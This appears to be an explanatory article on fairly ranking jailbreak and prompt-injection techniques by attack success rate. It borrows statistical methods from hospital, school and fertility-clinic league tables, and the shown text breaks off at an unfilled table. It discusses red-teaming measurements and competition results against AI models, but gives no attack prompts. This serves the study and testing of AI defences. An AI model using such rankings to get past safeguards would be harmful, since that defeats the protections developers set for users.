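# Ranking jailbreak techniques fairly when sample sizes differ by orders of magnitude

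## Attack success rates and why small samples fill both ends of a ranking

Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak technique is a recognisable way of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The term here includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Red teaming means looking for such weaknesses before someone with worse intentions finds them.

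Red teaming used to produce mostly descriptions of what had gone wrong. It now also produces numbers that people use to rank techniques. Many published rankings order techniques by how often they succeeded, although testers may have tried one technique ten times and another a hundred thousand times. Health services in Britain and the United States had the same problem when they began to publish league tables, which ranked hospitals or surgeons by an observed rate. Statisticians argued about those tables for years, and most of the tools that might make a jailbreak ranking fair came out of that argument.

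### What the rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. A technique that works in 3 trials out of 10 has an ASR of 30%. Studies define a trial differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) counts one prompt and the one response it draws as a trial. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaks, counts a whole conversation. Other studies count each harmful request as one trial and score it a success if any of k attempts works, a rate written ASR@k.

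The choice of denominator can change the ASR severalfold. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition, 464 people attacked AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions (cases where the attacker asked for a verdict) and 8,648 successes. The paper divides successes by attempts, which gives an ASR of 3.2%, while dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

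A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, must also decide whether each response counts as a success. Almost every jailbreak paper uses an automated judge, according to Gao's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026). Judges can disagree widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that unchanged requests, asked several times, had a success rate of 100% under a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when the model Qwen3 graded the answers.

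*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a team whose new jailbreak has an ASR of 65%, against 40% for an older one. These percentages accurately describe the trials the team ran, but the claim that the new jailbreak is better is about the true rates they estimate (the estimands, in statistical language). A clinical trial similarly uses the survival of its participants to draw conclusions about future patients. The paper's main concern is that two ASRs often estimate different things, which more data cannot fix. Small samples are a separate problem, which remains even when the definitions match exactly.

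### Why some techniques get ten trials and others a hundred thousand

Sample sizes differ partly because some searches for jailbreaks take too long to repeat a thousand times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to one model. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two such searches on systems released six months apart. One took an expert 10 minutes and the other took over 7 hours.

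The number of trials is a poor guide to a technique's merit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a toolkit that automatically recombined the building blocks of known attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. Automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts than human ones, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), but that does not make them worse, since they may still be faster. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts and found that manual attacks succeeded less often than automated ones (47.6% against 69.5%), but successful manual attacks were often quicker, by a factor of 5.2 in median cases.

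In a competition, nobody assigns the trials. Entrants in the Arena could switch freely between scenarios and models, and a few skilled people probably had an outsized influence on the results. When the organisers sorted the attempts by strategy, the rarest strategy had 1,152 attempts and the most common had 138,511. These counts probably depend partly on the results, because a competitor will presumably drop an idea after seeing it fail three times and reuse one that works. Early luck can therefore affect how large a strategy's sample becomes.

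### How far ten trials can stray

Suppose that a technique has a true success rate p, and that one trial has no influence on the next. Over n trials, the observed rate then scatters around p with a standard error (the typical size of the miss) of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a measured success rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so running a hundred times as many trials reduces it only tenfold. At a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points for 10 trials and 1.26 points for 1,000.

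Since nobody knows p, the textbook method substitutes the observed rate and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either way. The interval should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. This works well for 300 successes in 1,000 trials, but it can fail badly with ten. For 1 success in 10, the lower limit is −8.6%, which is impossible. For 0 in 10, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 10) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Read literally, this means ten failures would prove that the technique never works, yet a technique with a true rate of 20% fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%.

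The Wilson interval avoids this by leaving the unknown p inside the standard error. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error worked out at that same p. For 0 in 10, the largest such value satisfies p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10). Squaring both sides gives p² = 0.3842 × p(1 − p), so p is 0.3842/1.3842, or 27.8%. Ten straight failures are thus compatible with a technique that works more than a quarter of the time. The general formula, with p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96, is

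( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

| Successes / trials | Observed rate | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 0% | 0 to 0% | 0 to 27.8% |
| 1 / 10 | 10% | −8.6 to 28.6% | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| 3 / 10 | 30% | 1.6 to 58.4% | 10.8 to 60.3% |
| 30 / 100 | 30% | 21.0 to 39.0% | 21.9 to 39.6% |
| 300 / 1,000 | 30% | 27.2 to 32.8% | 27.2 to 32.9% |

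The last three rows would all appear as 30% in a ranking. Using a small-sample method matters much more than which one is used. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, a Bayesian interval from the beta distribution, which assumes at the start that all true rates are equally likely, runs from 10.9% to 61.0%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Some recent work on AI security uses Wilson intervals because the textbook interval performs poorly when proportions are near 0 or 1, as several are in *Breaking the Assumptions*. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports many cells with no false alarms, for which the textbook interval would have zero width. The upper Wilson limit is still 0.038% after 10,000 trials without a single event.

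Every interval in the table allows only for chance between independent trials. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark with ten trials for some of its tasks, gives the same warning about its own Wilson intervals. Ten jailbreak attempts that reword one request to one model will tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably even wider than these intervals show.

### Twenty equally good techniques

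In a hypothetical red-team exercise, twenty techniques each have a true success rate of exactly 20%. The testers give ten of them 10 trials each and the other ten 1,000 trials each. The correct ranking is a twenty-way tie, but the observed ranking will look very different.

If a technique has a true success rate of 20%, its chance of exactly k successes in ten trials is the number of ways to pick k trials out of ten, times 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ. That comes to 10.7% for no successes, 26.8% for one and 30.2% for two. The technique therefore has a 67.8% chance of two or fewer successes and a 32.2% chance of three or more.

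A ten-trial technique takes first place about 98% of the time. The chance that all ten of these techniques get two or fewer successes is 0.678¹⁰, or about 2%. In the other 98% of exercises, at least one has an ASR of 30% or higher. A technique with 1,000 trials averages 200 successes and would need 300 to match that, which is nearly eight standard errors above its average and practically never happens.

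A ten-trial technique also comes last about 99% of the time. Each has a 37.6% chance of scoring 0 or 1, so the chance that none of the ten techniques does so is 0.624¹⁰, or 0.9%. A thousand-trial technique would have to drop to 100 successes to match a rate of 1 in 10, again nearly eight standard errors below its average. In about 97% of exercises, ten-trial techniques take both first and last place.

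The gaps would also look large. In 72% of exercises, the top-ranked technique has a measured ASR of at least 40%, double its true rate, and in 68% the bottom-ranked one has 0%. The techniques with a thousand trials mostly have measured ASRs between 17.5% and 22.5%, so they rank in the middle and look mediocre.

Even a large real difference between techniques may not show in a ranking. Suppose we add a twenty-first technique with a true rate of 30% and 1,000 trials. It is the best technique by a wide margin, and its observed rate will be close to 30%. But in the same 72% of exercises, at least one ten-trial technique scores 40% or more and ranks above it.

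### Counties, schools and league tables

The same problem occurs outside AI. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, uses that title for the formula for the standard error of an average, because not knowing it is dangerous. Abraham de Moivre described the formula in 1730, and the one above is a special case of it. Wainer's best-known example is a map of kidney cancer in the United States. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, often next to each other. Their small populations explain both extremes, whereas clean air and fresh food could explain only the low rates. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths is in the lowest group, and a single death would put it among the highest.

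The same mistake helped lead the Gates Foundation and others to spend a good deal of money splitting up large schools. Supporters had pointed out that small schools were over-represented among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at fifth-grade scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as one would expect if size made no difference, but so were nine of the 50 worst. Across all the schools, size had essentially no relation to fifth-grade scores, and in eleventh grade the larger schools did better.

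*League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) is the classic case against ranking hospitals and surgeons, and much of it concerns uncertainty. A rank is even less stable than the rate behind it, because a small change in the rate can move a hospital or surgeon past many others with similar rates. The paper examines 17 of the 87 heart surgeons whom New York State had named in a table of death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The surgeon with the highest adjusted rate, 5.45%, also had the fewest operations of the 17, at 222. The 95% interval for that rate included the state average of 2.99%, while the intervals for two surgeons with lower rates and more operations did not. Ranking by rate would therefore have singled out the wrong surgeon as the clearest cause for concern.

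Other critics noticed that 46% of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year, and blamed the way the list adjusted for patients' illness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was normal in a ranking of people with broadly similar performance.

Their other large objection concerns case mix, the differences in what each unit had to deal with. If a hospital admits sicker patients, more of them will die, however good its care. For a jailbreak technique, the case mix is the requests, the target models and the attackers. A technique that people tried mainly against the weakest model will look strong. Statisticians can adjust for the differences they have measured, but in their examples this did not make the ranking reliable. After adjustment for pupils' earlier exam results, about two-thirds of all pairs of English schools and colleges still could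 not be told apart. Adjustment also gives people a reason to improve the records instead of the care. After New York's programme began, for example, the share of patients whom hospitals reported as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that official support for league tables of results, even adjusted ones, was "misplaced". They thought a ranking with proper intervals might still help pick out a few institutions at the extremes for closer study. A raw ranking is poor even for that purpose, because small samples collect at the extremes.

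## Medicare's hospital death rates: shrinkage and its critics

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, published death rates for several thousand hospitals on a website called Hospital Compare. Some of the hospitals had treated only a handful of patients with the relevant condition. Medicare kept these hospitals in the list but moved their rates most of the way to the national average, a technique statisticians call shrinkage. Most of the debate that followed was about whether the national average was the right target.

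### How Medicare estimated a death rate

Medicare first released data on deaths by hospital in 1986. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began publishing performance measures on Hospital Compare in 2005, according to the magazine The Hospitalist. One measure was the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days, which is about 15% nationally. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, studied 377,615 of these patients at 4,289 hospitals. The number of patients per hospital ranged from 1 to 2,782, with a median of 79.

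CMS used a hierarchical model, in which the true rates of all units come from one distribution and the analyst estimates that distribution from the data. If p is a patient's probability of dying, the model is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = hospital effect + patient effects

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The patient effects cover age, earlier heart attacks and other risks present on arrival. Most of the trouble came from assuming that the hospital effects all follow a single normal distribution, with the same mean for a rural hospital that sees three heart attacks a year as for a city hospital that sees two a day.

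CMS calculated a hospital's published death rate by dividing the rate its model predicted for the hospital's patients by the expected rate, which the model predicted for the same patients at a typical hospital, and multiplying the result by the national death rate. This compares each hospital with a national standard for its own patients, so it is a poor basis for comparing two hospitals with each other. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of one hospital with low-risk patients and an expected death rate of 6%, and another with very sick patients and an expected rate of 16%. If both do exactly as well as expected, both get a ratio of 1 and therefore the same published rate. The paper also points out that CMS warned users of its Hospital Compare website not to compare hospitals with each other.

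Their paper was a response to critics' complaints that the model hid differences between hospitals and made all small hospitals look average. CMS had paid for a review by six statisticians, whom the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS) appointed. One of them, Sharon-Lise Normand, had co-written the 2006 paper that proposed the model.

The committee defended shrinkage with the example of a hospital that has had two heart attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but hardly any hospital has a true rate below 5% or above 25%. Publishing any of these three figures would therefore be a mistake, and CMS still had to publish something. Shrunk rates also vary less from year to year, and with them the agency doesn't have to choose a minimum number of patients for reporting a rate. The committee accepted that shrinkage greatly reduces the differences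 between the published rates, and thought this was appropriate where the true differences are small.

Shrinkage can greatly narrow the range of death rates even when no hospital is tiny. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* covers 68 Swedish hospitals with at least 107 heart attack patients each. Their raw death rates ranged from 3.45% to 17.32%. After shrinkage, with no adjustment for how ill the patients were, they ranged from 6.27% to 12.21%.

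### The formula

The simplest form of shrinkage needs no patients or logarithms. Suppose that the true success rates of a set of jailbreak techniques have mean μ and variance τ² (the between-unit variance). One technique has a true rate of θ and an observed rate of y, which misses θ by a chance error with variance s² (the sampling variance). The shrunk rate is a weighted average:

shrunk rate = w × y + (1 − w) × μ

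Its error is w(y − θ) + (1 − w)(μ − θ). Since the chance error has nothing to do with how far the technique is from the mean, the expected squared error is

w²s² + (1 − w)²τ²

A large w lets in more of the noise in the technique's own trials, while a small w treats the technique as more average than it is. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when ws² = (1 − w)τ². Therefore

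w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose the mean is 20% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so τ² is 0.01. For a technique near the mean, s² is 0.2 × 0.8 / n, or 0.16/n. Here is what happens to two techniques that both have an observed rate of 40%:

| | 10 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 4 | 400 |
| Sampling variance s² | 0.016 | 0.00016 |
| Weight w on own rate | 0.385 | 0.984 |
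| Shrunk rate | 27.7% | 39.7% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 12.3 to 43.1% | 37.2 to 42.1% |

With these numbers, w equals n/(n + 16), so shrinkage has the same effect as adding 16 imaginary trials with a 20% success rate to each technique's record. The added trials outweigh the real ones for a technique tested 10 times but barely change the estimate for one tested 1,000 times.

The analyst has to estimate μ and τ². Observed rates vary partly because the true rates differ and partly by chance, so the analyst can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the observed rates and subtracting the variance expected from chance alone.

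In the earlier hypothetical exercise, twenty techniques all had a true rate of 20%. Chance explains all the spread in their observed rates, so the estimate of τ² should be close to zero and the shrunk rates should all end up near 20%. Adding the twenty-first technique, which has a true rate of 30% and 1,000 trials, raises the true τ² to about 0.00045. With that value, its shrunk rate is typically about 27%, while a lucky ten-trial technique with an observed rate of 40% drops to 21%. The best technique now ranks first, which it usually did not in the raw ranking.

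The same calculation can also give absurd results. It would shrink the rate of a technique that had worked ten times out of ten to 22.7%. A technique with a true rate of 20% would succeed every time in only about one in ten million sets of ten attempts, so the sensible conclusion would be that the first technique does not belong to the distribution. The formula does not allow for this, because it uses the same w however surprising the observed rate is. Some hierarchical models shrink extreme units less by replacing the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, which George and colleagues suggest as a possible improvement to the hospital model.

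### Why shrinking lowers the total error

At the best value of w, the expected squared error is ws², which is always less than the s² of the raw rate. In the example, the typical error of the ten-trial technique falls from 12.6 percentage points to 7.8, while that of the thousand-trial technique barely changes. This calculation requires knowing the distribution of the true rates. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved a stronger result that doesn't require this knowledge. If three or more measurements have normally distributed errors of equal, known variance, shrinking them all by a suitable amount gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. Shrinking them toward their own average requires at least four measurements. Shrinkage helps because chance errors tend to push observed values further apart than the true ones, and shrinking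 them undoes some of this.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tested the method on 18 major-league baseball players. They used each player's batting average over his first 45 times at bat in 1970 to predict his average for the rest of the season. The raw averages had a total squared error of 0.077. Shrinking them towards the group average cut this by a factor of 3.5, to 0.022.

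The guarantee covers the total error, so shrinkage can still make the estimate for any one player worse. This is most likely for units far from the average. Ash and colleagues describe unpublished work by Robert Wolfe and Jack Kalbfleisch, who compared the basic hierarchical model with one that estimates each medical centre separately. The hierarchical model had a lower error on average, but it had a higher error for exceptional centres and was worse at detecting them. This is a serious drawback when the goal is to find the most dangerous hospital or the most effective jailbreak.

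George and colleagues argue that in a hierarchical model with strong shrinkage, a badly chosen target can make the estimates much worse. They reject the common reading of Stein's result, that shrinkage can never do harm, because the result applies to a very special situation.

### The case against the national average

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) argued that this had happened at Hospital Compare. They examined Medicare claims for 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that the model's average death rate for small hospitals was significantly lower than the actual rate. Predictions improved significantly when they added each hospital's volume, the number of heart attack patients it treated.

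Earlier research had mostly found that similar patients are more likely to die at low-volume hospitals. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010), for example, studied more than 700,000 admissions each for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and found lower mortality at higher-volume hospitals for all three. Hospital Compare pulled small hospitals' estimated death rates toward the national average because it had little data on each hospital, but it had plenty of data on small hospitals as a group, and the group did worse than average.

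George and colleagues, who included Silber and Paul Rosenbaum, tested this on patients whose records they had not used to fit the models. They took the fifth of hospitals with the lowest volume, which had each treated at most 23 Medicare heart attack patients in three years. In the six months of the test, these hospitals had 1,302 patients. The researchers matched each one with five patients of similar age and health at the highest-volume hospitals. Matching mattered because patients at small hospitals were much older (84 on average, against 78) and more often had conditions such as dementia. The researchers then compared the actual deaths in the two groups with the models' predictions:

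| 30-day death rate | Low-volume hospitals | Matched patients at high-volume hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Predicted by the CMS model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Predicted with volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

The CMS model missed most of the difference. It attributed the high death rates at small hospitals almost entirely to sicker patients, because its assumptions largely ruled out other explanations.

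The remedy was to keep the shrinkage but change the target. In the simplest version, the mean of the hospital effects depends on volume:

mean hospital effect = a + b × log(volume + 1)

The old model is the special case in which b is zero. When b was estimated from the data, it was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096, which excludes zero. At that estimate, the same patient's odds of dying are nearly 40% lower at a typical hospital with 1,000 heart attack patients in three years than at one with 10. The new model still moves a small hospital's rate a long way, but towards the rate of other small hospitals.

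This changed the ratings of many hospitals. George and colleagues called a hospital's mortality high if its whole 95% interval was above the national average. The CMS model rated 30 of 4,396 hospitals as high. The researchers' most detailed model, which also included staffing and the ability to perform certain heart procedures, rated 1,028 as high. Among the 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume, the CMS model rated all of them as average, while the most detailed model rated 906 as high.

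Most of those 906 hospitals had too few patients for their own results to justify either model's rating. Their estimated death rates depended largely on the average for all hospitals in the old model and on the average for similar hospitals in the new one. The new target predicts deaths much better across the group, but it can make an excellent small hospital look worse than it is.

Ash and colleagues had raised this problem in 2012, when they considered Silber's proposal. They wrote that if some low-volume hospitals perform well, it would be unfair to move them too far towards a single low-volume target. They also worried that low volume may result from poor care, if patients and doctors have learned to avoid a hospital, which would make volume partly a consequence of what the model is meant to measure. Their other concern was that the adjustment for patients' illness may work less well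 at small hospitals, in which case part of those hospitals' apparent excess mortality is an error in the adjustment.

The committee neither endorsed nor rejected volume as part of the target, and asked for more study. It was more favourable to characteristics that do not depend on recent results, such as the number of beds, and thought that volume from earlier years would probably cause no problems either. George and colleagues later found that the number of beds was also strongly associated with mortality. They did not claim that low volume causes deaths, and they conceded that a good small hospital might be unable to overcome the poor results of its peers. They hoped it would help to publish intervals and to find other characteristics that distinguish good small hospitals from the rest.

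A shrinkage target that suits one condition may not suit another. In England, *Do small hospitals have lower quality?* found that heart attack mortality, which averaged 5.3%, was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower in hospitals with more than 550 beds than in those with fewer than 400. It found no statistically significant association between size and mortality for hip fractures or strokes. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that the odds of death were about 10% lower at high-volume hospitals, but the size of the effect varied widely between studies.

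Medicare's ratings were still disputed in 2020, when *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* again argued for taking hospital volume into account. Judging by the heart attack evidence, Silber and colleagues were right that the national average was a bad target for shrinkage. The committee's doubts are about what to use instead, and better predictions for small hospitals as a group do not resolve them.

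### Why the top of a shrunk ranking favours large samples

Even with a better target, a shrunk ranking can still depend on sample size. Gelman and Price (1999) showed in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* that this happens even when the model is exactly right. They simulated kidney cancer death rates for US counties, with true rates drawn at random, independently of population. The average county had 80,000 people. The tenth of counties with the highest raw rates had an expected average population of only 16,000, which is the effect behind Wainer's cancer map, while the tenth with the highest shrunk rates had an expected average of 190,000.

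The same thing happened with the sample sizes from a real survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in American homes. Officials had measured between 1 and 261 homes per county. Counties with fewer than about six measurements landed in the top tenth much too often by raw average and much too rarely by shrunk average.

The formula explains why. Raw rates have a variance of τ² + s², which is larger than the true variance τ², especially in small samples. Shrinking multiplies every deviation from the mean by w, so the variance of the shrunk rates is w²(τ² + s²), which simplifies to wτ². This is smaller than the true variance, again especially in small samples. In the running example, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 6.7% of techniques have true rates above 35%. If all the distributions are roughly normal, the chance that a technique's estimate is above 35% is as follows:

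| | 10 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Raw rate | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| Shrunk rate | 0.8% | 6.5% |

A technique with ten trials is therefore more than twice as likely as it should be to stand out in the raw list, but only about one-eighth as likely as it should be in the shrunk list. If an organiser publishes only a "top five", the choice of list partly determines whether it contains rarely tried or often tried techniques.

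Ranking by statistical significance also favours large samples, because with a very large sample even a trivial difference from the average is significant. Gelman and Price preferred to draw several plausible sets of true rates from the model and make a separate map from each. If the model is right, a county's chance of being in the top tenth of such a map does not depend on its sample size. A county with no data would be there on a tenth of the maps. But Gelman and Price thought several maps would confuse most audiences, and they knew of no satisfactory way to make a single map for general use. The same kind of simulation can give each unit a range of possible ranks, as statisticians have done for British fertility clinics.

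### Techniques that are new or hard to try

For a red team, the worrying case is a strong technique with few trials. In the exercise where the mean is 20% and the standard deviation is 10 points, suppose a new jailbreak truly works half the time. It will have about five successes after ten trials, which gives a shrunk rate of 31.5% and ranks it below an older technique with 320 successes in 1,000, whose shrunk rate is 31.8%. Shrinkage increases the typical error for the new technique from 15.8 percentage points to 19.4. The model's 95% interval, about 16% to 47%, excludes the true rate. Under the model, techniques this strong almost never occur, because 50% is three standard deviations above the mean.

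The formula also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Red teams should probably give underestimates more weight, because underrating a strong technique may leave a serious hole in a model's defences, while overrating a weak one wastes some time.

One could follow George and colleagues and shrink rarely tried techniques towards the average of other rarely tried techniques. But techniques are rare for different reasons. If competitors tried one a few times and gave up, the low count is evidence of weakness. If a technique is only a week old, the low count isn't evidence about its strength. If each attempt takes an expert many hours, like the seven-hour search that AISI described, the low count mostly reflects the time required, and the success rate could well be high. A target based only on the number of trials would not distinguish these cases. The COPSS committee's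 worry that volume is partly a result of quality applies here too.

Characteristics fixed before testing starts, such as a hospital's number of beds, would be better. For a jailbreak, these might include whether a person or a program writes the attack and how long one attempt takes. But CMS could estimate such effects from more than 4,000 hospitals. An exercise with twenty techniques may include only three slow, expert ones, and three noisy rates are a weak basis for a group average.

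Red teams can often test a technique again, whereas nobody can send extra heart attack patients to a small hospital to measure its death rate more precisely. With 80 trials instead of 10, the new jailbreak's expected shrunk rate rises from 31.5% to 45%, well above the older technique's rate. Until someone runs those trials, a table should show the raw count of 5 out of 10 beside the shrunk rate, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from other techniques.

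## British fertility clinics: how uncertain a rank is

In the 1990s the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics in the United Kingdom, began publishing how often each clinic's in vitro fertilisation (IVF) treatments led to a live birth. It gave a 95% interval for every rate and told patients to treat the figures only as a general guide. The media tended to turn such figures into league tables anyway. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998) estimated how uncertain each clinic's rank was in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*.

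The data covered 25,730 treatments at 52 clinics between April 1994 and March 1995. The smallest clinic started 68 treatment cycles and the largest 1,453. The Authority had adjusted the rates for differences between patients, such as age, cause of infertility and number of earlier treatments. The adjusted rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%, with a national average of 14%.

This was a fairly easy case for ranking because the clinics really differed. The intervals of 18 clinics excluded the national average, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such clinics. Most clinics also had hundreds of cycles, so the hierarchical model that Marshall and Spiegelhalter tried made little difference.

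The ranks were still very uncertain. All 18 of those clinics clearly belonged in either the top or the bottom half of the table, but only five clinics clearly belonged in the top quarter and only one, King's College Hospital, in the bottom quarter. King's had a rate of 8.6% from 1,453 cycles. The clinic with the lowest rate had started only 147 cycles, too few to place it in the bottom quarter with confidence. Southmead General Hospital came sixth from the top with 21.5%, but it had only 82 cycles and might have belonged in the bottom half. The smallest clinic, Newham General, could have ranked anywhere from third from the bottom to third from the top.

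Even a large sample left ranks uncertain in the middle of the table. Bourne Hall had a rate of 14.1% over 1,315 cycles, enough to estimate its true rate to within about two percentage points. But 18 of the 52 clinics, including Bourne Hall, had observed rates within that range, so its rank could have been anything from 15th to 36th from the bottom.

Ranks also moved a lot from year to year. Of the 47 clinics with results for two successive years, only five had a statistically significant change in their rate. Sheffield's clinic fell 22 places after its rate dropped 4.2 percentage points, a change that could have been due to chance. Only three clinics moved more than 23 places, and their changes were probably real. One of them, in Nottingham, rose 36 places as its rate went up by 13.6 points. The correlation between the two years' ranks was 0.65, so the ranking wasn't pure noise, but a move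 of ten or twenty places meant very little by itself.

### Simulating the ranks

Marshall and Spiegelhalter used a simulation to find each clinic's rank interval, the range of ranks it could plausibly hold. For each clinic, the simulation draws a plausible true rate from a normal distribution centred on the observed rate. The distribution is wider for smaller clinics. The simulation ranks the 52 draws, records each clinic's rank, then repeats the process with new draws.

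Three fictional clinics, A, B and C, illustrate this uncertainty. Their observed success rates are 4%, 5% and 6%, with 95% intervals of 3–5%, 3–7% and 3–10%. Each round of a simulation draws a possible rate for every clinic. The first round draws 4.69%, 6.36% and 7.85%, which leaves the clinics in their observed order. The second draws 4.01%, 5.71% and 5.00%, so B overtakes C. Over 10,000 rounds, C has the highest rate in 70%, B in 21% and A in 9%.

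For each of the 52 clinics, they sorted the 10,000 simulated ranks from lowest to highest. The ranks in positions 250 and 9,750, which are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, are the ends of the clinic's 95% rank interval.

The method is easy to run and explain, but it can fail when true rates are equal or nearly equal. The twenty equally good techniques in the earlier exercise all share first place, but their simulated rates almost never tie, so each round spreads them over ranks 1 to 20. In a long table of tied units, a unit with a middling observed rate will get an interval that excludes its true rank of first. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, proved that for a closely related method, the chance that the interval covers the true rank falls towards zero as the number of tied units grows.

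Near ties also cause trouble, even though exact ties may be rare in practice. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) tested an extension of the simulation that was meant to give a 90% chance that all the intervals in a table would be right. No two units in the test were exactly equal, but the standard deviation of their true values was only half the sampling error. All the intervals were right in 47% of trials with 10 units, 3% with 30 and practically none with 50.

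### Counting the units that are surely better or worse

A safer method starts from the differences between units. A technique's rank depends only on how many others are better, so the analyst can compare it with each of the others and count the comparisons with a clear result. If there are K units, the interval is

best possible rank = 1 + number of units surely better

worst possible rank = K − number of units surely worse

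"Surely" means that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on one side of zero. The intervals must be wide enough that, with probability of, say, 95%, all of them contain the true differences. When they all do, both counts are right and the true rank lies between the two limits. The method still works when units are tied, because it doesn't have to decide which of two similar units is ahead.

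Mogstad and colleagues demonstrate this with five American local areas, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults. Trenton had the third-highest estimate. One area was surely better and one surely worse. The other two could have been either, because their estimates were too close to Trenton's or too uncertain, so Trenton's rank was between 2 and 4. Al Mohamad and colleagues use the same counting rule with John Tukey's 1953 test for comparing every pair in a group.

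Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020), in *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, give each unit an interval for its own value instead of calculating differences. They widen all the intervals so that they hold jointly, then see which ones overlap. Their example ranks the American states and Washington, DC, by average travel time to work, from shortest to longest. Alabama's interval was 23.5 to 24.3 minutes. Twenty states had intervals entirely below it, 18 had intervals entirely above it, and 12 had intervals that overlapped it, so Alabama's rank was between 21 and 33.

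This version needs only published estimates and margins of error, but it is less precise. If two units have standard errors s₁ and s₂, their intervals separate only when the gap between the estimates exceeds a multiple of s₁ + s₂. A direct test of the difference requires the gap to exceed a multiple of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is smaller than s₁ + s₂. The multiple is somewhat larger for the direct test because there are more pairs than units, but the required gap is usually still smaller. In simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, the overlap method mostly gave much wider rank intervals. *Comparing Methods for Constructing Confidence Regions for Rankings* (2026), from the US Census Bureau, also found that testing differences was more precise, but the advantage was much smaller for 51 units than for nine.

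### One unit or the whole table

A 95% rank interval can be marginal or simultaneous. A marginal interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rank of one unit, which the reader chose before seeing the results. Simultaneous intervals have a 95% chance of all containing their units' true ranks. If 52 marginal intervals were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be only 0.95⁵², or about 7%.

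A marginal interval is enough for a hospital manager who wants to know where their own hospital stands. Anyone who reads down the table to see who is on top needs simultaneous intervals, because searching for the top units picks out ones that were lucky. The fertility study used marginal intervals, but it looked at all 52 clinics to count the six that clearly belonged in the top or bottom quarter. Simultaneous intervals might well have given a lower count.

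Marginal and simultaneous intervals differ in how many comparisons the analyst must allow for. A marginal interval for one of 52 clinics involves 51 differences, while simultaneous intervals for all of them involve 1,326 pairs. For people who care only about the top of a table, Mogstad and colleagues construct a set that contains all of the best units, or all of the top five, with a stated probability. This set can be smaller than the set of every unit whose simultaneous interval reaches the top.

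### Four techniques, one of them tried ten times

Suppose a red team has tested four jailbreak techniques. W worked in 4 of 10 trials, while X, Y and Z had 1,000 trials each. The table gives the 95% rank intervals computed by each method, where rank 1 is the highest true success rate.

| Technique | Successes / trials | Observed rate | Observed rank | Simulated interval | Marginal interval from differences | Simultaneous interval from differences |
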